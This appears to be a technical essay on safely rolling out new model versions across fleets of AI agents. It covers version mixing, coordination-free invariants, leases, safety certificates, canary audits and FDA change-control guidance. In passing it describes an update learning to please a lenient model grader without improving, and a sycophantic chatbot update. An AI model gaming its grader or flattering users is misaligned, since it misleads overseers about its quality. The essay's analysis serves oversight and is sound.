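An agent that keeps long-term notes needs both labels, which keep each task on one version, and F1-style steps, which keep the stored notes readable by both versions. Giving each version its own memory would not remove this need. Users who moved to version 2 would lose access to their earlier notes until the operator converted them, and version 2 would still have to read the converted notes. Separate memories also don't help when both versions act on the same thing outside the fleet, such as a customer's bank account.

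### Accepting a weaker rule during the change

Sometimes no sequence of steps keeps every rule in force throughout an update, but a weaker rule is enough to prevent serious harm. Dolev and Herman (1997) developed this idea in *Superstabilizing Protocols for Dynamic Distributed Systems*. They started from self-stabilization, a strong form of convergence in which a system returns to correct operation from any state. Self-stabilization alone does not limit what happens during the recovery.

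If a superstabilizing system is working correctly when a machine or link joins or leaves the network, it also guarantees that a weaker condition, called the passage predicate, holds until the system is fully correct again.

One of their protocols gives each machine in a network a different colour from its neighbours, much as nearby radio transmitters need different frequencies. If a new link connects two machines of the same colour, one of them gives up its colour and goes without until it finds a free one. Some machines may temporarily have no colour, but no two neighbours ever use the same one.

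For a fleet that handles refunds, the full rule might be that every valid refund request succeeds and no order gets two refunds. During an update, the operator could enforce only the second requirement, which would make some customers wait. The Kubernetes limit on missing copies is also a simple passage predicate, but it covers only how many copies are running, not what they do.

The weaker rule is hard to choose because it must exclude the harm in question and still be one the fleet can keep while its copies differ. The guarantee also holds only if the system has recovered from one change before the next begins. If changes overlap, only eventual recovery is certain. An operator who relies on a passage predicate therefore has to finish each update before starting another, much as F1's administrators wait for old leases to expire.

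### Rules that copies can keep without consulting one another

Copies that share data can protect a rule by consulting one another before every change, but then each has to wait for the others. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, work out when copies can skip this step. In their model, each server checks a change against the rule using only the data it has, applies the change, and later merges its data with the other servers' data.

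Let *I* be the rule and ⊔ the merge. A set of operations is invariant confluent if, for any two states *D*₁ and *D*₂ that servers can reach from a common starting point without breaking the rule:

*I*(*D*₁ ⊔ *D*₂) = true

Bailis and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for servers to keep the rule at all times, respond without consulting one another, and still converge.

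One rule that passes is that every employee in a payroll database must have a last name. Merging can't break this rule, because any record without a last name must have come from a server that had already broken it. But a rule that every employee number must be unique fails if users can choose the numbers. If one server adds Stan as number 5 and another adds Mary as number 5, each server's data are valid until they are merged.

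The answer depends on the operation as well as the rule, as these examples show:

| Rule | Operation | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| No record contains a forbidden value | Any change | Yes |
| Employee numbers are unique | Use a number that the user chose | No |
| Employee numbers are unique | Take a number from the server's own range | Yes |
| Every employee's department exists | Add an employee | Yes |
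| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department | No |
| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department and all its employees | Yes |
| A balance stays above a minimum | Add to it | Yes |
| A balance stays above a minimum | Subtract from it | No |

Copies in a fleet of AI agents can maintain the rule "no stored note contains a credit card number" even if they work separately and merge their notes later. Each copy can check its own notes, and merging clean notes cannot produce a card number if the merge leaves each note unchanged. Working separately can break the rule "no order gets two refunds", because two copies may each see that an order has had no refund and then each issue one.

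In its payroll example, *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) lists three choices for a rule that fails. The system can reserve numbers in advance, reject one of the conflicting entries, or weaken the rule. Rejecting an entry works for employee numbers, but a bank may not be able to recall a second refund. Reserving is safer. For example, an operator who wants 1,000 copies to spend no more than $10,000 a day in total could allow each copy $10. The total would then stay within the limit even if the copies could not communicate, but no copy could pay a $12 refund by itself, even on a day when the others spent nothing.

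#### Two safe versions that are unsafe together

During a rollout, the set of operations has to include those of both versions, because each version may pass the test alone while the combination fails. Suppose the rule is that no note may link to a missing document. Agents on version 1 write notes that link to stored documents. Version 2 copies the relevant text into the note instead, so it deletes any document that no note links to. A version 2 agent may then delete a document before it sees a new version 1 note that links to it, and merging the two changes breaks the rule.

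Copies on version 1 don't delete documents, and copies on version 2 don't create new links. But in a mixed fleet, a copy on version 1 may add a link to a document while a copy on version 2 that hasn't yet received the link deletes the document. After the merge, the note links to a document that no longer exists. The operator can prevent this by blocking deletions until every copy runs version 2 and all notes have merged. F1 also uses intermediate states to delay an operation until no incompatible version remains.

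#### How much coordination costs

Databases can process changes much faster when they avoid coordination. On a standard benchmark, Bailis and colleagues processed new orders 25 times faster than the best earlier result. They estimate that coordinating a change between data centres in Virginia and Oregon takes at least 83 milliseconds, which limits changes to the same item to about 12 a second.

Such a delay would matter little to most AI agents, because a model often takes several seconds to write an answer. Two agents also rarely need to change the same order at the same time. An operator can therefore reasonably make agents check with a central record before each payment or deletion, even where a fast database would skip the check. The more serious problem arises when a copy cannot reach the central record at all.

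### The choice that a cut-off copy faces

Suppose a network failure separates two copies, and a customer asks both of them to refund the same order. Neither copy can find out what the other has done. If both pay, they break the rule that an order is refunded only once. If a copy waits to avoid this, it must also wait when it has received the only request, and a customer with a valid request then gets no refund until the network recovers. Better software can't remove this choice, because the copy has the same information in both cases.

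Hellerstein generalises earlier proofs of this kind, showing that a system can stay both available and consistent during such a failure exactly when any answers the separated parts are allowed to give can later be combined into a permitted answer that extends them all. "Copy A paid the refund" and "copy B paid the refund" cannot be combined if only one refund is allowed. The operator can avoid this conflict by making one copy responsible for each order. That copy can decide alone during a network failure, but customers who can reach only other copies have to wait.

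The same reasoning applies to withdrawing a faulty version. A copy that has received a withdrawal notice can act on it immediately, because later news cannot change the fact that the operator issued it. But a copy that has received no notice cannot assume that none was issued, since a network failure may have delayed it. Leases solve this by making a copy's permission to serve expire unless the copy renews it.

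Suppose a failure cuts off 200 of the 1,000 copies in the example fleet from the operator for two hours, though users can still reach them. Just after the failure begins, the operator withdraws the version these copies run. Without leases, they would answer 400,000 requests on the withdrawn version. With a ten-minute lease, they would answer at most about 33,000 and then stop. But if the operator had not withdrawn the version, the lease would have left about 367,000 requests unanswered for no benefit, unless the other 800 copies had capacity to take them.

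A shorter lease limits the harm from a withdrawn version but makes brief network problems more likely to stop healthy copies. The right length depends on which outcome is worse and on how safely a copy can stop. An F1 server can shut down immediately, but a robotaxi would first have to find somewhere to pull over.

The lease must also cover answers already in progress. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) describes a suitable check in vLLM, which gives each request a version label and discards output if a newer version replaced it while it waited in a queue. Those labels track interrupted agent tasks, but an operator could apply the same check to model versions. This would correspond to the deadline on F1's writes.

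A copy that loses contact does not always have to stop completely. If the rule concerns only refunds, the copy can keep answering questions about opening hours and postpone refunds until it regains contact. If the rule is that no withdrawn version may answer anyone, the copy has to stop answering altogether.

### Proving compatibility and sampling it

These methods are hard to apply to AI mainly because engineers can prove that two schemas are compatible but can usually only test whether two models are. F1's proof covers every possible set of stored data, because a schema determines exactly what each operation does. For example, deleting a row removes its entry from every index in the schema. No equally exact description exists of what a language model will do with a note that another version wrote.

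A new model version may be able to read an old version's KV cache but behave differently than it would with its own. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) studies updates that leave a model's size and core structure unchanged, so the new version can read the old cache without conversion. The study gives the new version the same text twice, once with its own cache and once with the old one, and measures how much its next-token probabilities differ. Across four model updates, reuse was more reliable in models that were better at retrieving information. These results are evidence about those four updates but do not guarantee that the next one will be compatible.

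Testing also takes many trials when failures are rare. By the rule of three, an operator needs 300,000 hand-overs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100,000 fail. The operator has to repeat the test for each new pair of versions, in both directions.

#### Moving rules into ordinary software

Operators can still prove a good deal about the ordinary software around a model. If a payment service accepts only one refund per order number, no order gets two refunds, whatever any version of the model requests. Bilal and colleagues call such a barrier a "verification wall", because every action has to pass a check outside the model before it takes effect. The wall doesn't require model versions to agree on anything, but the operator has to update the check carefully, since old and new versions of the check could also disagree.

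These checks protect only what the operator has specified. Bilal and colleagues note that even a sound check can fail to prevent harm if its information is out of date or equipment does not carry out the approved action. Bailis and colleagues similarly warn about incomplete rules. A payment service that limits refunds to one per order will still pay a refund to the wrong person unless another rule forbids it.

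With a fixed format for notes, like the one Goyal and Ray tested, such checks can cover more of the fleet's behaviour. But software can verify only that a "priority" field contains "high", "medium" or "low", not that both versions use "high" to mean the same thing.

#### Rules about meaning

Some of the most important rules, such as "no copy gives dangerous medical advice", depend entirely on what the answers mean. Software has no exact definition of dangerous advice to check against. An operator can have a second model screen the answers, but that model also learned its behaviour from data, so only testing can show how often it makes mistakes.

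For these rules, the most useful method is keeping each task on one version, because the operator doesn't need to know how the versions would interact. Suppose tests show that version 1 gives dangerous advice in at most 1 in 80,000 tasks and version 2 in at most 1 in 50,000. If each limit holds for the users that version serves, and tasks share nothing, the mixed fleet gives dangerous advice in at most 1 in 50,000 tasks on average, whatever share each version handles. This only limits how often the harm occurs, so it is weaker than an invariant. If tasks share notes, the limit no longer follows, and the operator also has to test the two versions together.

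## What a safety certificate for a staggered rollout must show

Before starting a rollout, an operator may have to convince a regulator, an insurer or a large customer that the rollout will not cause unacceptable harm. A safety certificate is a written argument for this, with premises that a reviewer can check one at a time. Test results support some premises, and proofs about ordinary software support others.

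Suppose the operator of the example fleet wants to certify that no order ever gets two refunds, that the fleet causes at most 300 expected harms in any 24-hour period during or after the rollout, and that every copy ends up on the same acceptable version.

### The argument, premise by premise

The certificate needs seven premises:

1. Each version, running alone, keeps to the stated limits. Here, it harms someone in at most 1 in 100,000 requests and never refunds an order twice.
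2. Mixtures of versions also keep to the stated limits, or the operator prevents them. Here, at most 1 in 20,000 hand-overs between versions fails, and no mixture causes a second refund.
3. Software enforces a limit on how many versions run at once and how long an old one may remain. Here, the limits are two versions and 72 hours.
4. At these rates, and with the traffic the fleet actually handles, every stage fits its harm budget.
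5. An order to stop or roll back takes effect on every copy within a known time, such as five minutes.
6. Copies can take irreversible actions only within fixed limits.
7. The rollout ends with every copy on the same version, and that version is acceptable.

The 50% stage has the tightest budget, because it has the most hand-overs between versions. In 24 hours the fleet handles 24 million requests and, if it makes 100,000 hand-overs an hour, 1.2 million mixed ones. Counting each failed hand-over as one harm, the expected total is at most:

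24,000,000 / 100,000 + 1,200,000 / 20,000 = 240 + 60 = 300

The other stages have fewer mixed hand-overs and stay below 300. After hour 72 there are none, so the limit falls to 240 a day.

### What goes wrong without each premise

Suppose version 2 exceeds its limit and harms someone in one of every 10,000 requests, but nobody notices because the harm is bad advice that people enjoy. The arithmetic in the budget calculation is still correct, but the rate is wrong. The 50% stage causes more than 1,300 harms, and the finished rollout causes 2,400 a day.

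Two versions that each work correctly alone can clash when they run together. For example, version 1 might mark an order "done" after paying the refund, while version 2 marks it "done" when a manager has approved the refund but a copy still has to pay it. Either version alone pays each refund once. In a mixed fleet, a copy on version 2 finds an order that version 1 has marked "done" and pays the refund again.

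The operator has tested version 1 with version 2, and version 2 with version 3, but not version 1 with version 3. Version 2 can read notes in both an old and a new format, while version 3 reads only the new one. If version 3 arrives at hour 60, while some copies on version 1 are still writing notes in the old format, a copy on version 3 may miss a warning about a customer's penicillin allergy. A single copy left on version 1 could cause the same failure months later.

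A limit on the failure rate does not limit the total number of failures, so the total can exceed its budget when traffic grows. Suppose a new feature makes agents hand over work five times as often. Mixed hand-overs would then cause 300 failures in the 50% stage instead of 60, even though every rate stays within its limit. With the 240 harms from ordinary requests, the total would be 540.

The operator needs to be able to stop a rollout quickly because test results can be wrong. Suppose version 2 passes its tests but causes harm in 1 in 1,000 requests once half the fleet runs it. This adds 495 harms an hour to a stage whose expected harm may already equal its budget of 300. If a stop order reaches every copy within five minutes, at most about 41 extra harms occur after the operator gives it. A steady rollback over 24 hours, about as long as OpenAI needed in April 2025, would allow nearly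 6,000.

**Harm that nobody can repair.** Suppose version 1 fails by giving rude answers, and version 2 fails by permanently deleting customers' files. Both fail on 1 in 100,000 requests, so the same certificate would allow 240 customers a day to lose their files. An action that destroys a million customers' records also counts as only one harm in the budget. The operator therefore has to limit what a single action can do, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days or capping the size of a payment.

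A rollout can be left with no acceptable way to end. Suppose the stored files for version 2 become corrupt at hour 60, so no more copies can load them. At hour 72, the copies on version 1 lose their permission to serve. The remaining copies fail to load version 2 as they restart, until none are serving. The fleet then gives no harmful answers, but it is also useless. The operator could instead roll every copy back to version 1, but the fleet would then agree on a version the operator no longer considers acceptable, because it has a security hole that the update would have closed.

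A proof of eventual agreement would rule out the silent fleet if only running copies count and at least one must keep running. It would not rule out the return to the insecure version. To show that the final version is acceptable, the operator has to name it and provide test results for it. Eventual agreement therefore supports only part of the last premise and none of the other six, which limit what the fleet can do before it agrees.

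### What an operator can prove and what it can only estimate

A proof that no bad state occurs covers every history the system can produce, if the proof's assumptions hold. A statistical bound allows some harm, has a small chance of being wrong, and applies only to requests like those in the tests. A certificate for a language model needs both, because proofs can cover the software around the model but not the meaning of its answers.

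| What the certificate must show | Realistic support for a language model |
|---|---|
| Each version keeps to its limits alone | Statistical bound on harmful answers; proof for rules that outside software enforces, such as one refund per order |
| Mixtures keep to their limits | Proof that the load balancer never mixes versions within a task; statistical bound where versions share notes |
| Few versions, for a limited time | Proof, using leases |
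| Each stage fits its budget | Arithmetic from estimated rates and measured traffic |
| Stop orders arrive in time | Proof that a copy's permission to serve expires; regular drills |
| Irreversible actions stay limited | Proof, if every such action passes through ordinary software |
| The fleet ends on one acceptable version | Proof of agreement, if the operator can eventually reach or replace every copy; statistical bound on the version itself |

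For dangerous advice, an honest certificate would give a maximum rate, the confidence behind it, and the kinds of user it covers.

If a certificate contains ten statistical bounds, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the operator can allow each bound only a 0.5% chance of being wrong. Showing that no more than 1 in 20,000 mixed hand-overs fail then requires about 106,000 such hand-overs without a failure, instead of 60,000. The first two stages of the example rollout would supply about 480,000, so the operator could test this limit before the 50% stage.

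An average can also hide a rare disaster. In the example, a version that improved a thousand answers but destroyed one hospital's records could still have a better average than its predecessor. Lonkar recommends setting separate hard limits for such disasters instead of including them in an overall score. No improvement in the answers should make up for breaking a rule about deletion.

### Checks before a version becomes active

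Research published in 2026 supplies methods for several of these premises. Bilal and colleagues make the broadest proposal in their review of research on AI agents that help run computer networks. Their "operational assurance contract" lists, for each level of an agent's authority, the tools it may use, the evidence it needs, the independent checks it must pass, its budget, and the operator's duties for rollout, rollback and audit. An agent that only reads logs would face lighter requirements than one that changes a live network.

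The review found fairly strong evidence for agents that look things up or diagnose faults, and much weaker evidence for agents that change systems. Bilal and colleagues present the contract as their own synthesis, so it is a good checklist for a certifier, but no test results support it as a whole.

Qin and colleagues tested a set of checks on a simulated robot arm whose skills receive upgrades. Before an upgraded skill becomes active, their system checks whether existing software can still call it, whether existing rules still cover what it can do, whether it behaves within expected bounds, and whether the robot can still recover if it fails.

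Asking about recovery reveals faults that the other questions may miss. In the paper's example, a new gripping skill succeeds more often but uses 40% more force and skips a check of the gripper's alignment. Each grip stays below the force limit, so a guard that checks actions one at a time would allow it. But the rollback procedure relies on the alignment check, so the operator can no longer undo the upgrade as reliably. A fleet has the same problem if version 2 changes stored notes so that version 1 cannot read them.

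The first round of checks accepted all 18 good upgrades and blocked 18 of the 24 deliberately faulty ones. The other six were close to the threshold and went on to later stages, which include tests in isolation, shadow deployment and monitoring after activation. The full process activated no unsafe upgrade in 15 simulated runs of six upgrade rounds each. When new versions took over immediately, the rate of unsafe activation was 60% in the last round.

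Zero failures in 90 rounds is good evidence that the checks help, but by the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 round in 30, or higher if rounds in the same run resemble one another.

The robot succeeded at 65.5% of tasks with no upgrades, 67.4% with checked upgrades and 72.9% with immediate ones. On these averages, checked upgrades gave only about a quarter of the improvement that immediate ones did. The difference between checked and immediate upgrades was not statistically significant, but Qin and colleagues calculate that 15 runs were too few to reliably detect a difference of that size.

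Qin and colleagues also estimated what happens without particular stages, much as a certifier might remove one premise at a time. Without rollback, the system detected as many faulty upgrades, but unsafe activations rose from 0% to 8.3% and successful recoveries fell from 79.6% to 4.2%. With only the checks on the skill's interface and permissions, unsafe activations rose to 16.7%. Most of these figures come from recalculating recorded runs with a stage switched off. They reran the simulation for two of the reduced versions, and the results differed from the recalculated figures by less than two percentage points.

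These experiments support the premises about single versions and rollback. They provide no evidence about mixtures, because the robot is a single machine and only one version of a skill controls it at a time.

### A canary state before commitment

Lonkar proposes moving each update to an AI agent through four states: candidate, audit-passed, canary and committed. The operator freezes the candidate and tests it on cases that weren't used to develop it. If it passes, it enters the canary state, where it runs with limited traffic, tools and permissions. It becomes permanent only if it meets criteria the operator set in advance. The agent may not modify itself during the canary state, because the operator would then be watching a different version from the one that passed the audit.

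The audit also corrects for graders that are too generous. Many developers use a model to score another model's answers, and an update may learn to please the grader without improving. Lonkar therefore has a more trustworthy procedure, such as a panel of human experts, score a separate sample as well. The update passes its main test only if:

measured improvement − sampling margin − upper bound on the grader's exaggeration ≥ required improvement

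In a simulation with scores from 0 to 1, harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10, and the required improvement was 0.05. A grader that exaggerated by 0.25 made a harmful update look like an improvement of 0.15. Without the correction, the audit accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns of ten updates each. With the correction, it accepted no harmful updates.

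The correction works only if the second sample resembles the first. In another simulation, the grader again exaggerated by 0.25, but the sample used to measure the exaggeration showed only 0.05. The audit then accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns. A second sample of users' approval of OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for example, would probably have been as favorable as the first.

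Lonkar tested the statistics without a real agent and states that the guarantee does not prove that an agent is safe. The method can show that an update is better on average, on the cases tested, as judged by the reference procedure. It cannot undo a payment or an email that the canary has already sent, so Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions beforehand and controlling them more strictly.

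Frequent updates make the audit more demanding. Lonkar divides the permitted error rate α among updates, much as a sequential test divides it among looks at the data. On each of *R* tests, update number *j* gets an allowance of 3α/(π²*j*²*R*) for the measured improvement and an equal allowance for the grader's exaggeration.

With α at 5%, three tests, and a good update that beats the pass mark by 0.1, the first update needs 84,564 cases per test and the hundredth needs 231,929. A company that released an update every five hours, as Cursor has done, would reach its hundredth in about three weeks.

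Lonkar's fixed reference version guards against gradual decline but can become outdated. The operator may replace it only after testing the new reference against the old one. If each of ten replacements allows a loss of half a percentage point, and the current version may fall one point below the latest reference, it can end up six points below the original reference. A certificate for the latest update should include this running total.

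### What US medical regulators ask about an update

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves plans for future changes to AI software in medical devices. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can make the changes covered by an approved plan without a new application for each one. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely impact.

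In the December 2024 version, FDA gives the example of software that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Its ability to detect real emergencies must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the retrained software passes, the manufacturer can release it under the plan. If the retrained software can also predict emergencies, the manufacturer needs a new application before advertising this, because the plan did not include tests of prediction.

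The guidance covers single versions thoroughly. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one, which guards against the gradual decline that Lonkar describes. It also recommends assessing how the changes affect one another and what they do together. A version that fails its tests for reasons the manufacturer cannot resolve must not go into use. The recommendations are not binding, but departing from an approved plan can make it illegal to sell the device.

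FDA also asks about the period when a new version is spreading. Manufacturers should consider:

- when and how the update will reach devices, for example automatically while a device is idle
- how it will affect "legacy users", and whether users may refuse it
- how users will see which version produced a result
- how the manufacturer will track harm separately for different updates
- whether there are criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version
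- how to reduce the risks of the update process itself

These questions would help a certifier check that the operator can find and reverse a bad update. But none of the guidance's questions about update procedures covers which devices should change first, what share should change at each stage, or what happens when copies on different versions work together. One question is whether the software needs testing alongside other equipment that supplies its input or uses its output. A manufacturer could extend that test to older versions of its own software.

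Suppose a hospital has updated the monitors on one ward but not on another. Nurses on the ward with the old monitors have learned that many alarms are false. A nurse who moves between the wards may respond too slowly to an alarm from an updated monitor, even though that alarm is more likely to be real. Each version could pass every test on its own, because the failure arises when the same person works with both.

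The FDA does not require devices to run the same software version, even eventually. A plan may include "local" changes, which adapt the software to a particular hospital or patient, as long as the manufacturer explains what justifies the differences. For these devices, regulators already judge the effects of each version without relying on convergence.

The guidance's examples are specialised tools with measurable tasks, and it was not written mainly for chatbots. Most of the plans FDA had reviewed by December 2024 were for devices based on machine learning. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. A certifier could use that comment process to ask how manufacturers should test two versions that share patients' notes.

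### Urgent fixes

The main practical objection to such a certificate is that it takes time, and delay can do harm. The delayed fix considered earlier lowers the rate of harm from 1 in 10,000 requests to 1 in 100,000, and every hour of waiting for it allows 90 avoidable harms. A week of extra testing would allow about 15,000, roughly three times as many as the entire three-day rollout would.

An overly cautious audit can also reject good updates. In the simulation, Lonkar's corrected audit accepted only 53% to 76% of the beneficial updates with 5,000 cases in each sample, but accepted all of them with 20,000. An operator under pressure may not have time to collect the larger samples.

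The ordinary budget doesn't work for an urgent fix. Version 1 already causes 2,400 harms a day, so no rollout could stay below 300, and enforcing that limit would only keep the faulty version in service. The operator can instead give the fix its own budget, based on how the update compares with the harm of waiting. For example, the update might have to reduce the known harm and cause no more than 50 expected harms of any new kind in a single stage.

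The operator can meet that budget with a faster schedule, such as one hour each at 1%, 10% and 50% before updating every copy. The delay then leads to about 215 avoidable harms instead of 5,162. Before starting, the operator needs only 600 tests without a new kind of harm, because the first stage handles 10,000 requests. If no such harm appears during the rollout, the limits on expected new harms in the next hour are 30, 14 and 5. These match the limits for the next day on the slower schedule, because the evidence and the exposure shrink by the same factor.

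The faster schedule gives the operator less evidence about how version 2 will behave after the rollout. By the time every copy runs version 2, it has handled 610,000 requests instead of 14.64 million. Even if none of those requests caused a new kind of harm, up to 118 could do so on the first full day, compared with 5 after the slower rollout. The operator therefore has to keep monitoring closely after the copies agree. Three hours is also too short to detect harms that develop over days, so the fix should change as little as possible beyond the fault it corrects.

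The operator can prepare most of the certificate before any emergency, because the limit on versions, the time to stop a copy, and the controls on payments and deletions don't depend on what the fix contains. Under the FDA's plans, the agency similarly reviews the method once, and the manufacturer then applies it to each covered change. Some compatibility checks are also fast. In the more realistic physics simulation by Qin and colleagues, all checks before activation took two to five seconds per upgrade, though tests of a language model would take longer.

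An operator could abuse the faster route by calling every update urgent. Lonkar recommends assigning updates to risk levels before testing them and not changing the meaning of the results afterwards. The certificate should also define an urgent fix in advance, such as one that corrects a harm measured above a stated rate. If even three hours would be too long, the operator can first switch off the dangerous function, as Zoox did when it suspended driverless service, and then test the fix at the normal pace.
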